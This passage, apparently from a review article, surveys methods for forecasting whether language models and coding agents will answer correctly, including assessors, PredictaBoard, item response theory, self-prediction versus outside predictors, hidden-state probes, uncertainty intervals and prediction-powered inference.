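An AUROC of 0.84 is also less impressive on such a mixed collection, because an assessor can score well just by recognising which task a question belongs to. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27 percent on a chemistry benchmark to 99 percent on date arithmetic. If a model gets 95 percent of one task right and 35 percent of another, with equally many questions from each, an assessor that recognises only the task has an AUROC of 0.83, even though it can't tell a hard question from an easy one within either task. On new tasks, an assessor can't rely on having seen the task before, but it can still gain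 from rating one whole task as harder than another.

The collection was also tidier than the questions people ask in practice. The researchers removed questions that GPT-4o rated as badly labelled, subjective or ambiguous. They then removed about 12 percent of the rest because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right.

Fitting the forest for one base model takes about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning LLaMA took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. But GPT-4o has to rate each new question on every scale, writing up to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning each time. For a short question, the forecast could take more computation than the answer. Fewer ratings may be enough, since the six most informative scales predicted success about as well as the full set. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, worked about as well as GPT-4o as the rater, and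 the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B was moderately worse.

### PredictaBoard

Pacchiardi and colleagues built PredictaBoard to compare assessors on the same data. It contains the results of 41 language models on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with up to ten options per question. For 38 of the models, it also has results on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen to challenge language models. The researchers trained assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on held-out MMLU-Pro questions and on all of BIG-Bench Hard. They combined four kinds of text representation with three classifiers for each language model, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs.

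PredictaBoard measures the assessors' discrimination with AUROC. It also uses the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the forecast $a(x_i)$ and the result $v_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i)-v_i\bigr)^2$$

Lower is better, but the score depends on the base model's accuracy. Forecasting the average every time gives 0.25 for a model with 50 percent accuracy and 0.09 for one with 90 percent. *Winkler's score* corrects for this. It is 0 for an assessor that always forecasts the average accuracy $c$, 1 for a perfect assessor, and negative for one that does worse than the average. When a forecast $a$ is above $c$, its contribution is

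$$\frac{(1-c)^2-(1-a)^2}{(1-c)^2}\ \text{ if the answer is right},\qquad \frac{c^2-a^2}{(1-c)^2}\ \text{ if it is wrong}$$

For a model with 70 percent accuracy, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.89 if the answer is right and −3.56 if it is wrong. Forecasts of 0.9 therefore raise the total score only if more than 80 percent of the answers they are made for are right.

Ranking model-assessor pairs by forecasting skill alone would favour a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable. PredictaBoard therefore also measures how useful the model and assessor are together. An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows the model's accuracy on the remaining questions as the assessor rejects more questions with low forecasts of success. The *predictably valid region* is the largest share of questions the model can answer while keeping its error rate within a chosen tolerance.

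Suppose a model answers ten questions. The results, ranked from the highest forecast of success to the lowest, are four right, one wrong, two right, one wrong, one right and one wrong. Accepting all ten answers gives 70 percent accuracy. If the organisation tolerates 20 percent errors, it can accept the first seven answers, six of which are right, so the region is 70 percent of the questions. If it tolerates 10 percent, it can accept only the first four.

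On held-out MMLU-Pro questions, most assessors were close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7 and a Winkler's score near 0.15. No text representation was consistently best. The predictably valid region was fairly large at a tolerance of 20 percent, partly because the best base model was already 75 percent accurate. It shrank sharply at 10 percent and was near zero below 5 percent.

The difference from Zhou and colleagues' 0.84 on familiar tasks is probably partly because MMLU-Pro is a single exam, so assessors gain less from recognising the type of task. Pacchiardi and colleagues also fine-tuned small language models as assessors, but these did worse than the classifiers trained on embeddings.

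Forecasts were worse on BIG-Bench Hard, particularly in calibration. The pairs with the largest valid regions were also different, so an organisation that chose its assessor by its results on familiar questions might have chosen badly for new ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot the loss but don't summarise it in one number. The drop in the valid region can't be attributed to lost predictability alone, because the second test lacked some of the strongest base models. The three versions of GPT-4o, including the most accurate model on MMLU-Pro, had no results on BIG-Bench Hard.

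Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the worst mistakes of the assessor that gave GPT-4o its largest valid region at the 20 percent tolerance. The questions that GPT-4o got wrong despite high forecasts were short, and many seemed simple. Those it got right despite low forecasts were very long, and many were about law or engineering. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered a legal problem about a shop owner who carried undeclared cash into Canada, although the assessor had forecast only a 35 percent chance of success. This suggests that the assessor relied heavily on length and subject, which are only loosely related to difficulty. The researchers instead attribute the mistakes to GPT-4o's unpredictability and consider the forecasts reasonable.

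### The choice of training target

Some tasks have degrees of error instead of right or wrong answers. A model that forecasts household energy use can be off by a little or a lot, and an organisation might want to predict its squared error. The obvious way is to train the assessor on squared errors, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether it is better to train it on another measure of error and convert the forecast afterwards.

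They used ten datasets with numerical targets and ten with classes. For each, they trained up to 255 versions of base models built from decision trees, then trained assessors on the results. No question appeared in both an assessor's training and test data, even paired with a different base model.

For numerical targets, the best measure to train on was the *logistic error*. If $e$ is the base model's error and $\bar e$ its average absolute error, the logistic error is

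$$L=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-|e|\ln 3/\bar e)}-1$$

The logistic error is 0.5 for an error of average size and 0.93 for one three times as large. The squared error would be nine times as large, so a few extreme cases can dominate training on squared error. With one common type of assessor, training on the logistic error gave better forecasts of squared error than training on squared error itself, with eight more wins than losses across the ten datasets. For absolute error, the margin was three.

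Keeping the sign of the error made forecasts worse, although it preserves more information. An assessor that can't predict whether the base model will be too high or too low forecasts a signed error near zero, which wrongly implies that the base model will be accurate. For classification, training on the logarithm of the probability that the base model gave to the right class worked best. It outperformed direct training in eight of ten datasets for one alternative score and in nine of ten for another.

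The gains were often small, and the study measured only whether forecasts ranked cases in the right order. A converted forecast can rank cases well and still be too high or too low. If half of the errors in a group are 1 and half are 3, the average error is 2, and squaring it gives 4, but the average squared error is 5. Anyone averaging the forecasts over a batch would need to correct for this. The choice of error measure also matters little for answers graded only as right or wrong, because changing the measure only changes the numbers assigned to the two outcomes.

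### Agents on long tasks

Forecasting success before a run is more useful when the run is expensive. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Psychometrics* that testing one AI coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, costs $350 to $500 on average. They forecast which tasks an agent will solve by adapting *item response theory*, which exam designers use to estimate candidates' ability and questions' difficulty.

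An agent consists of a language model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and instructions. If $\theta_m$ is the ability of the model, $\theta_s$ the contribution of the scaffold and $\beta_j$ the difficulty of task $j$, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(\theta_m+\theta_s-\beta_j),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

An agent with a model ability of 1.0 and a scaffold contribution of 0.5 has a 67 percent chance of succeeding on a task of difficulty 0.8 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2.5.

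Ordinary item response theory can estimate a task's difficulty only after some agents have tried it. Ge and colleagues used it to estimate the difficulties of old tasks, then fitted a linear model that predicts a task's difficulty from embeddings and a language model's ratings of, for example, how easy the result is to verify. On all four coding benchmarks they tested, these forecasts ranked successes above failures better than the agent's average success rate did. The forecasts also beat a simple baseline on benchmarks absent from the training data.

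The descriptions include the reference solution and the tests that the agent's code must pass. Benchmark designers have both, and the method is mainly meant to help them judge how difficult new tasks are. An organisation with a real software problem has no reference solution, so its forecasts would have to rely on the problem statement and the existing code.

A simpler option is to ask an agent for its chance of success, but agents are too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on 35, 22 and 27 percent of tasks. All three overestimated their success, both before starting and after finishing. In one example, an agent forecast a 72 percent chance of success before writing any code, on the grounds that the problem was clear and the error message pointed straight to it.

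Newer agents are still overconfident on long engineering tasks. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), models forecast their hidden test scores after reading the full log of their own run. Their average forecasts were 13 to 40 points too high, although the models had far more information than an assessor has.

Agents can, however, be too pessimistic about how long a task will take. *AgentTime* (2026) compared running-time forecasts by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 with separate runs on 222 tasks. The agents tended to overestimate, and one of Astra's forecasts was 80 hours. An organisation deciding whether to start a long run would therefore need to use past runs to correct an agent's estimates of both success and running time.

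### From one generation of models to the next

Zhou and colleagues' demand ratings describe questions, so they remain valid when a new base model appears. The random forests do not carry over to a new model, because each is fitted to one model's results. Ge and colleagues' method can forecast results for a new combination of a known model and a known scaffold, but not for an unknown model, and they left agents built on unknown models out of their tests.

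GPT-4o answered 71.3 percent of the same 16,108 questions correctly, and o1 answered 84.3 percent. An assessor calibrated for GPT-4o and not updated for o1 would forecast an average success rate of about 71 percent, which is 13 points too low.

Raising every forecast would correct the average but not the forecasts for particular questions, because models don't improve equally at everything. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained to reason were clearly better at logical and quantitative problems and at identifying relevant information, while knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. A question whose logic was hard for GPT-4o might be easy for o1, but one that required an obscure fact might still be hard.

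Testing the new model on a small set of questions takes less work than starting again. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single assessor shares information across many models, so that each new model needs results on fewer questions. In Ge and colleagues' formula, a new model with a familiar scaffold adds one unknown number, its ability, if the tasks keep their relative difficulty. The questions also have to be hard enough. Zhou and colleagues' scales stop at 5+, and they propose a second set of ratings from 5 to 10+ for the hardest questions.

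Extrapolating past progress is a poor substitute for new results. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) fitted a trend to the *task horizons* of leading models released before the coding-agent era. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. All eight later models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, and the median was 3.6 times the prediction.

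## Does a language model predict its own errors better than an outside model does?

An assessor learns where a model fails from the model's past results. The model's internal state may contain more information about a particular question, such as whether the model has retrieved a stored fact or is about to guess. If it does, the best forecasts should come from the model itself or from a classifier that uses its internal state. Otherwise, an organisation can use one outside predictor for all its models, including closed ones.

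A model can forecast its own errors well without any privileged information about itself, because questions that are hard for one model are often hard for others. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore sets the stricter test of whether a model does better than a second model given the same external information.

### The case for self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic language models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first of their two methods, the model answers a question, then receives a new prompt that contains the question and answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "true", called P(True), is its confidence in the answer. With worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored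 above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall. Without examples, most scores were close to 0.5.

The second method needs only the question, so it makes the model its own assessor. For each question in the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the researchers generated 30 answers and counted how many were right. They then added an output to the model and fine-tuned it to predict the share of correct answers, which they called P(IK), for "I know". If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target was two-thirds.

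P(IK) was well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers also tested two versions of it on other kinds of task, one trained on trivia alone and the other on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. Neither version was trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
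| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia gave better-than-chance forecasts on every other task, but calibration transferred poorly. On story completion, the forecasts were low for almost every question. Their Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time.

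P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18 percent for a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, and rose to 78 percent when the researchers put an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. A predictor that had learned only which topics are hard would not have shown this rise, although an outside model could also have used the article.

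Kadavath and colleagues recognised that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they trained two 12-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text and compared their forecasts on trivia questions that only one of them got right. The model that got the question right gave a forecast 5 to 7 points higher on average. They also trained each model to predict the other's results. One model predicted its own results better than the other did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846. The two models predicted the second model's results equally well.

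### Two models predicting each other

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with larger models in *Generalized Correctness Models* and reached a more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models of similar size, to predict their own and each other's results on the multiple-subject exam MMLU. They ran two versions, giving the predictor either the question alone or the question and the other model's full response.

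Llama and Qwen each predicted, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen's were right 78.2 percent of the time. But Llama answers about 78.3 percent of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would do just as well. We can't tell from these accuracies whether either model had learned anything about Llama's errors. The AUROC is more informative, because a constant prediction would score 0.5.

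| Predictor | Model whose answers it predicts | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models' correctness. When the responses were visible, Xiao and colleagues attribute its lead to greater knowledge, since Qwen answers 83.5 percent of MMLU correctly. A model that can work out the right answer can use it to check another model's response. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

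That conclusion is slightly too strong for forecasts made from the question alone. When two predictors are compared on one model, a difference between them could reflect self-knowledge or general ability. A fairer test compares the average AUROC when both models predict themselves with the average when they predict each other. Both averages include the same two predictors and the same two sets of results, so differences in ability largely cancel. The table makes this comparison for Kadavath and colleagues' two models and for every trained pair for which Xiao and colleagues report AUROC.

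| Pair of models | Input | Predicting themselves | Predicting each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues' two models | Question | 0.868 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Question | 0.738 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question | 0.729 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | Question and response | 0.783 | 0.797 |
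| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | Question and response | 0.813 | 0.830 |

When given only the question, the models in Xiao and colleagues' tests predicted their own errors slightly better than an outside model did in all four pairs, by 0.005 to 0.013 AUROC. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.01, so any one of these differences could be chance. Four differences in the same direction are weak evidence of a real but very small advantage.

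With the response visible, the outside model did better in both pairs. This may be because a model tends to rate its own wrong answers as plausible, while a different model may not make the same mistake. Kadavath and colleagues had already found that models judged answers from smaller models more easily than their own.

Fine-tuning might have hidden some of the models' original ability to predict their own results, so Xiao and colleagues also compared five small models without fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five, with AUROCs ranging from 0.79 for its own results to 0.84 for Mistral-7B's. Mistral-7B predicted its own results with an AUROC of only 0.63.

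### One predictor for eight models

An outside model can learn from the records of many models at once. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the MMLU results of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contains the question, the name of the model that answered, its response, and whether the response was right. The predictor's forecast is the probability it assigns to the word "yes" when asked whether the response is correct.

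For each of the eight models, this general predictor had a higher AUROC than a specific predictor fine-tuned on that model's records alone. The averages were 0.866 and 0.825. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 0.890 and 0.857. Even for Qwen3-8B's own answers, training on all eight models' records worked better than training on its own records alone (0.867 against 0.835).

The general predictor also had eight times as many training examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the specific predictor for Llama3.1-8B reached 0.894 and the general one 0.912. The difference fell from 0.033 to 0.018, so nearly half of the original advantage came from longer training.

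Removing parts of the input shows where the forecasts for Llama3.1-8B come from.

| Predictor's input | AUROC, Llama3.1-8B's records only | AUROC, eight models' records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The largest gain in both columns comes from adding the chosen option, which the predictor can compare with its own knowledge of the subject. The rest of the response adds less but still helps, partly because its wording can reveal uncertainty. The other models' records improve the forecast even when the predictor has only the question, which suggests that the models tend to fail on similar questions. The answering model's name matters little. Removing it lowered the AUROC in the middle row from 0.852 to 0.847.

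The general predictor transferred well to models outside its training data. For Phi-3-mini, it had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own records. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the two predictors were about equal, with 0.877 for the general one and 0.876 for the one trained on the model's own records. An organisation could therefore start forecasting a new model's errors before collecting any records from it, at least on familiar kinds of question.

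The general predictor was less well calibrated on new kinds of question. When trained on MMLU and tested on TriviaQA, it still ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, but its expected calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023. A forecast of accuracy on a batch of questions, made from its probabilities, could therefore have been off by up to about 10 percentage points.

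Recalibrating on 5 percent of the TriviaQA records, or about 700 questions, reduced the calibration error to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged. Correcting the probabilities took far fewer labels than training a new predictor would have.

Organisations that can't fine-tune a predictor can put past records in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past questions, with Gemma3-27B's responses and results, and asked it to state its confidence in a new response. The AUROC rose from 0.725 to 0.796. The smaller Qwen3-8B didn't benefit from the examples.

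### Accuracy and output consistency

The simplest way to get a forecast from a language model is to ask it how likely it is to be right. But models trained to follow instructions often state high confidence in wrong answers, as *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten small open models, before they answered each multiple-choice question, for their percentage chance of getting it right. These estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with the models' true accuracy.

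The researchers then fine-tuned each model, together with a linear probe on its last layer, to predict its own accuracy. The average correlation rose to 0.73 on new topics from the same collection. Because both the training and the format changed, some of the improvement may come from reading the forecast from a probe instead of asking for it in words.

Their main question was what the models had learned. They measured two properties of each answer, both calculated from the probabilities of the options. Accuracy is the probability of the right option. *Output consistency* measures how concentrated the probability is on one option, whether or not that option is right:

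$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. Suppose option A is right.

| Probabilities of A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The first and last rows have the same output consistency, but the model is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. An accuracy forecast based on consistency would be high for both.

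Something like this happened when researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from 18 medical subjects and tested it on three others, including ophthalmology. Plotted against true accuracy, its forecasts formed a U shape. They were high when the model gave nearly all its probability to the right option, lower when it spread the probability over several options, and high again for many questions where its accuracy was close to zero. On those questions, it reliably chose the same wrong answer. Plotted against output consistency, the forecasts were close to a straight line, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for accuracy.

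The pattern was reversed on arithmetic, where the same model's forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with output consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplications, and the training data included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the training and test sets were much more alike than the medical subjects were.

To test whether this similarity explained the difference, the researchers evaluated every trained model on all the collections. Forecasts from models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on science and medicine. Forecasts from models trained on science or medicine tracked output consistency on every collection. The models also learned to track output consistency first. Later in training, their forecasts approached the true accuracy on the science and medical training questions, but not on the test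 questions.

The researchers also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training data, using the average distance between its text embedding and those of the 100 nearest training questions. For each question, they calculated whether the forecast was closer to accuracy or to output consistency. Forecasts tended to be closer to output consistency for questions farther from the training data, with a correlation of 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation.

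Arithmetic probably contributes much of that correlation. When the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, forecasts on arithmetic no longer followed accuracy more closely than they followed output consistency, and the correlation with distance fell to 0.07. Forecasts on the other collections still followed output consistency, which rules out the simplest explanation, that a probe at the end of the network merely copies the answer probabilities the network is about to produce.

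A forecast that follows output consistency is still useful, since it had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on the medical questions. But it can mislead in subjects where the model is often confidently wrong. Suppose a model gives 800 of 1,000 answers with near certainty in each of two new subjects, and is right on 95 percent of them in one subject and 70 percent in the other. The forecasts would be the same for both, although the model would make 40 confident errors in the first subject and 240 in the second.

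Yax and colleagues tested only small models, on multiple-choice questions, without letting them reason before answering. A model that reasons can change its answer partway through, so its answer probabilities before reasoning may be of little use for predicting the final result. The study also used only one embedding model to measure distance.

### Probes on hidden states

A language model's *hidden states* are the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each piece of text. Many studies have trained probes to predict from these states whether the model's answer is right. For example, Alves and Vermeersch's white-box predictor, described earlier, beat three predictors that used only the text. Such results show that hidden states contain useful information, but that information may not be specific to the model, because another model's hidden states for the same text might work as well.

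In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to several models and trained probes on each model's hidden states to predict whether one model, the target, would answer correctly. They used five datasets, three testing factual knowledge and two testing mathematics. On the full test sets, a probe on the target's own hidden states had no reliable advantage. On the factual questions, its AUROC was between 0.014 lower and 0.021 higher than that of the best probe on another model.

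But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical ones. On those questions, evidence that the outside model will succeed is also evidence that the target will. The researchers therefore tested the same probes, without retraining them, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own hidden states now gave a better forecast in nearly every case on factual questions, by up to 0.034, but gave no advantage on mathematical ones.

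The advantage on factual questions was absent in the first layers and began to grow about a third of the way through the network. This fits with the advantage coming from the model's retrieval of particular facts, which depends on what it learned in training. The difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can detect. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the same advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

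Testing only on questions where the models differ puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions, the target must be wrong whenever the outside model is right, so evidence in the outside model's hidden states that it has the answer is misleading about the target. The test can show that some information is specific to each model, but it exaggerates how much an organisation would gain by using that information. The full test sets give a better estimate of the gain, which was close to zero.

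Much of what the probes detected was familiarity with the topic. When the researchers gave the target only the names and nouns from each question, its probes kept about three-quarters of their advantage over chance on two of the factual collections and one of the mathematical ones. On simple word problems, the probes did no better than chance, because the names and nouns don't show what to calculate.

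### Reasoning models

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report results more favourable to internal information. They trained probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before it generates anything, to predict whether it would succeed at mathematics and programming tasks. In most settings, the probes beat predictors based on the question's length or its word counts. But word counts are a much weaker outside predictor than another language model.

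The forecasts also became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B has three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Success in mathematics | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised the AUROC at high effort to 0.76. On the related task of predicting the model's average success over several attempts, however, the network did much worse than the linear probe at the same effort.

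One explanation is that the outcome depends on what happens during the reasoning, which the hidden states at the start can't fully capture. If so, probes that read the hidden states partway through would do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained such probes on six reasoning models. They split the reasoning at each intermediate answer and used the hidden state at that point to predict whether the answer was right.

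On test questions from the same collection as the training data, nearly all the probes had AUROCs above 0.7, and the best exceeded 0.9. The calibration error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's score was high enough shortened the text by up to 24 percent without reducing accuracy. The model had therefore often kept reasoning after reaching an answer that the probe could already identify, from the model's hidden states, as probably right.

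These probes transferred better between collections of mathematics problems than between subjects. For one model with eight billion parameters, a probe trained on school mathematics had an AUROC of 0.82 on school mathematics, 0.80 on harder competition problems and 0.56 on logic puzzles. On the still harder AIME competition, its AUROC was 0.69 and its calibration error rose to 0.25. Like Xiao and colleagues' outside predictor, the probes needed new labels for a new subject.

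Zhang and colleagues did not compare the probes with an outside model that read the same reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did compare predictions from hidden states with predictions from the visible text. It studied a model that passes its data through the same layers several times, and predicted whether an answer would be right from the hidden states over the question and the first 48 tokens of the response. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, this predictor had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for one based on word counts and 0.515 for one based on simple features of the text. A fine-tuned language model was a stronger text-only predictor, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every predictor of that kind.

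The study did find a signal in the hidden states when it compared two answers to the same question. The question's difficulty is the same for both answers, so this signal must concern the particular attempt. Only 45 of the 412 responses in the main comparison were wrong, so the estimates are imprecise.

### Where the evidence agrees and how to test the rest

The findings of Xiao et al. and Yax et al. are more alike than their conclusions. Both found that training on past results greatly improves forecasts, though less on new subjects. Yax et al. call accuracy tracking a "third-person" skill because an outside observer could learn it from the same records. Xiao et al. successfully trained such an observer.

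The two kinds of predictor got worse in different ways on new subjects, probably because only one of them could read the answer. Yax and colleagues' models made their forecasts before answering, so on an unfamiliar subject they had little to go on except how concentrated their answer probabilities would be. Xiao and colleagues' predictor read the answer and could check it against its own knowledge. That would explain why its ranking of answers held up when it moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, even though its calibration did not.

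An outside model is therefore most useful for catching confident errors. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training data, its hidden states may look the same as when it has learned a fact. A second model can catch the error only if it has learned the right answer, so it should be at least as capable as the first and preferably trained on different data.

Information from the base model is more likely to help with factual questions, where models differ in what they have learned, and with telling apart several attempts at the same question. An outside predictor can use the consistency of the base model's outputs as an extra feature. This consistency can be calculated from the answer probabilities or, for a closed model, estimated by asking the same question several times. Xiao and colleagues' predictor had only the text, so their results don't show how much this feature would add.

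Yax and colleagues also leave open whether output consistency tracking is really "first-person", as they describe it, because they trained each model only on its own results. An outside model might learn to predict from the question alone which topics make the base model answer consistently. Training a second model on the same records and testing it on distant questions would settle this. If the second model tracked the first model's output consistency as well as the first model does, the information would have to be in the question; otherwise, the first model would have an advantage over an outside observer.

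Such a test should have each model predict both itself and the other, so that greater predictive ability isn't mistaken for self-knowledge. It could also select questions on which the base model's result differs from that of a third model, which would reduce the handicap in Ashuach and colleagues' comparison. For reasoning models, the outside predictor should receive the same partial reasoning as the probe. If the probe still predicted better, its advantage would have to come from something the model had computed but not written down.

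## How can the forecast be checked, and how many human labels does that take?

Whether forecasts come from the base model or an outside one, an organisation has to decide how much to rely on them for each new batch. It can estimate their likely error from experience with other datasets, which takes no new labels, or it can have people label a sample of the batch and check the forecasts against those labels.

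### Intervals that need no new labels

Besides the base model and the performance predictor, Elder and colleagues trained a third model, the *uncertainty model*. It estimates how far a batch forecast is likely to be from the truth, which gives an interval around the forecast.

The uncertainty model learns from batches where the forecast's error is known. It needs thousands of them, so the researchers simulated drift in the fifteen tabular datasets on which they had compared their predictors. For each simulation, they split the records into two groups by a threshold on one feature, such as the interest rate on a loan. They drew the training and test data mostly from one group and the new batch mostly from the other. The proportions ranged from an even mix, which gives no drift, to complete separation. They trained a base model and a predictor, made a forecast for the new batch and recorded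 the forecast's error. Fifteen proportions, two features, five random seeds and two kinds of base model gave 300 simulations for almost every dataset.

The uncertainty model takes 76 features of a batch as input. Most of them compare the new batch with the old test set, for example by the distance between histograms of the base model's confidence on each. The most useful features came from *drift models*, which are domain classifiers like those used for reweighting. If these classifiers can easily separate old records from new ones, the inputs have changed a lot.

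An interval can be so narrow that it misses the true accuracy, or so wide that it is useless. The researchers combined both faults in one cost. If $\delta$ is the forecast's error on a batch and the interval extends $u$ on either side of the forecast, the cost is

$$C_\alpha=\alpha\max(\delta-u,0)+(1-\alpha)\max(u-\delta,0)$$

If the forecast is off by 5 points and $\alpha$ is 0.9, an interval of 2 points on either side has a penalty of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one of 8 points has a penalty of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The average penalty is lowest when the error stays within $u$ with probability $\alpha$, so the best interval at $\alpha=0.9$ contains the true accuracy 90 percent of the time.

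The researchers tested the uncertainty model on each dataset after training it on the others. The table gives the average cost for forecasts by their twelve-feature meta-model, with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.95. The last column is for a kind of drift that the uncertainty model had not trained on. To create this drift, they picked a record at random and removed the 50 to 70 percent of the old or new data that was most similar or least similar to it.

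| Interval | Cost, same kind of drift | Cost, different kind of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average forecast | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| Standard error, rescaled on simulated drift | 1.77 | 1.15 |
| Fixed width, tuned on simulated drift | 1.83 | 1.16 |
| Uncertainty model | 1.33 | 0.97 |

Ordinary standard errors do badly because they measure only chance variation, and drift adds errors that don't shrink as the batch grows. A fixed width tuned on the simulations achieved more than half of the uncertainty model's improvement over standard errors. An organisation that doesn't want to maintain a third model could therefore get much of the benefit by using a fixed width instead.

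These intervals don't account for concept shift. Every simulation selects records by their inputs and leaves their labels unchanged, so none of them includes an input whose right answer has changed. In the concept-shift example described earlier, the forecast was 81 percent and the true figure was 73 percent. The uncertainty model would have returned the same interval if the right answers had not changed, because none of its features depends on the new labels. Adding concept shifts to the simulations would widen the intervals for every batch without showing which batches needed it.

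### Correcting a forecast with a small sample

No method without labels works for every kind of shift, but labelling a random sample of the new batch lets people estimate the model's accuracy whatever has changed. Suppose the batch in that example has 10,000 cases and people check a random 200 of them. The forecasts for these 200 average 80 percent, but the model is right on only 144, or 72 percent. Since the forecasts are 8 points too high on the sample, subtracting 8 points from the 81 percent forecast for the whole batch gives a corrected estimate of 73 percent.

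Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. If $\hat p$ is the forecast for a case and $s$ is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, the estimate from $N$ unlabelled and $n$ labelled cases is

$$\hat A=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat p_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-\hat p_i)$$

The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the forecasts are, as long as the sample is random and the predictor was not fitted to the sample's labels.

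Good forecasts make the estimate more precise. To see by how much, multiply every forecast by a weight $\lambda$. With plenty of unlabelled cases, the average forecast over the batch is known almost exactly, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. If $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_p$ are the standard deviations of $s$ and $\hat p$, and $r$ is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

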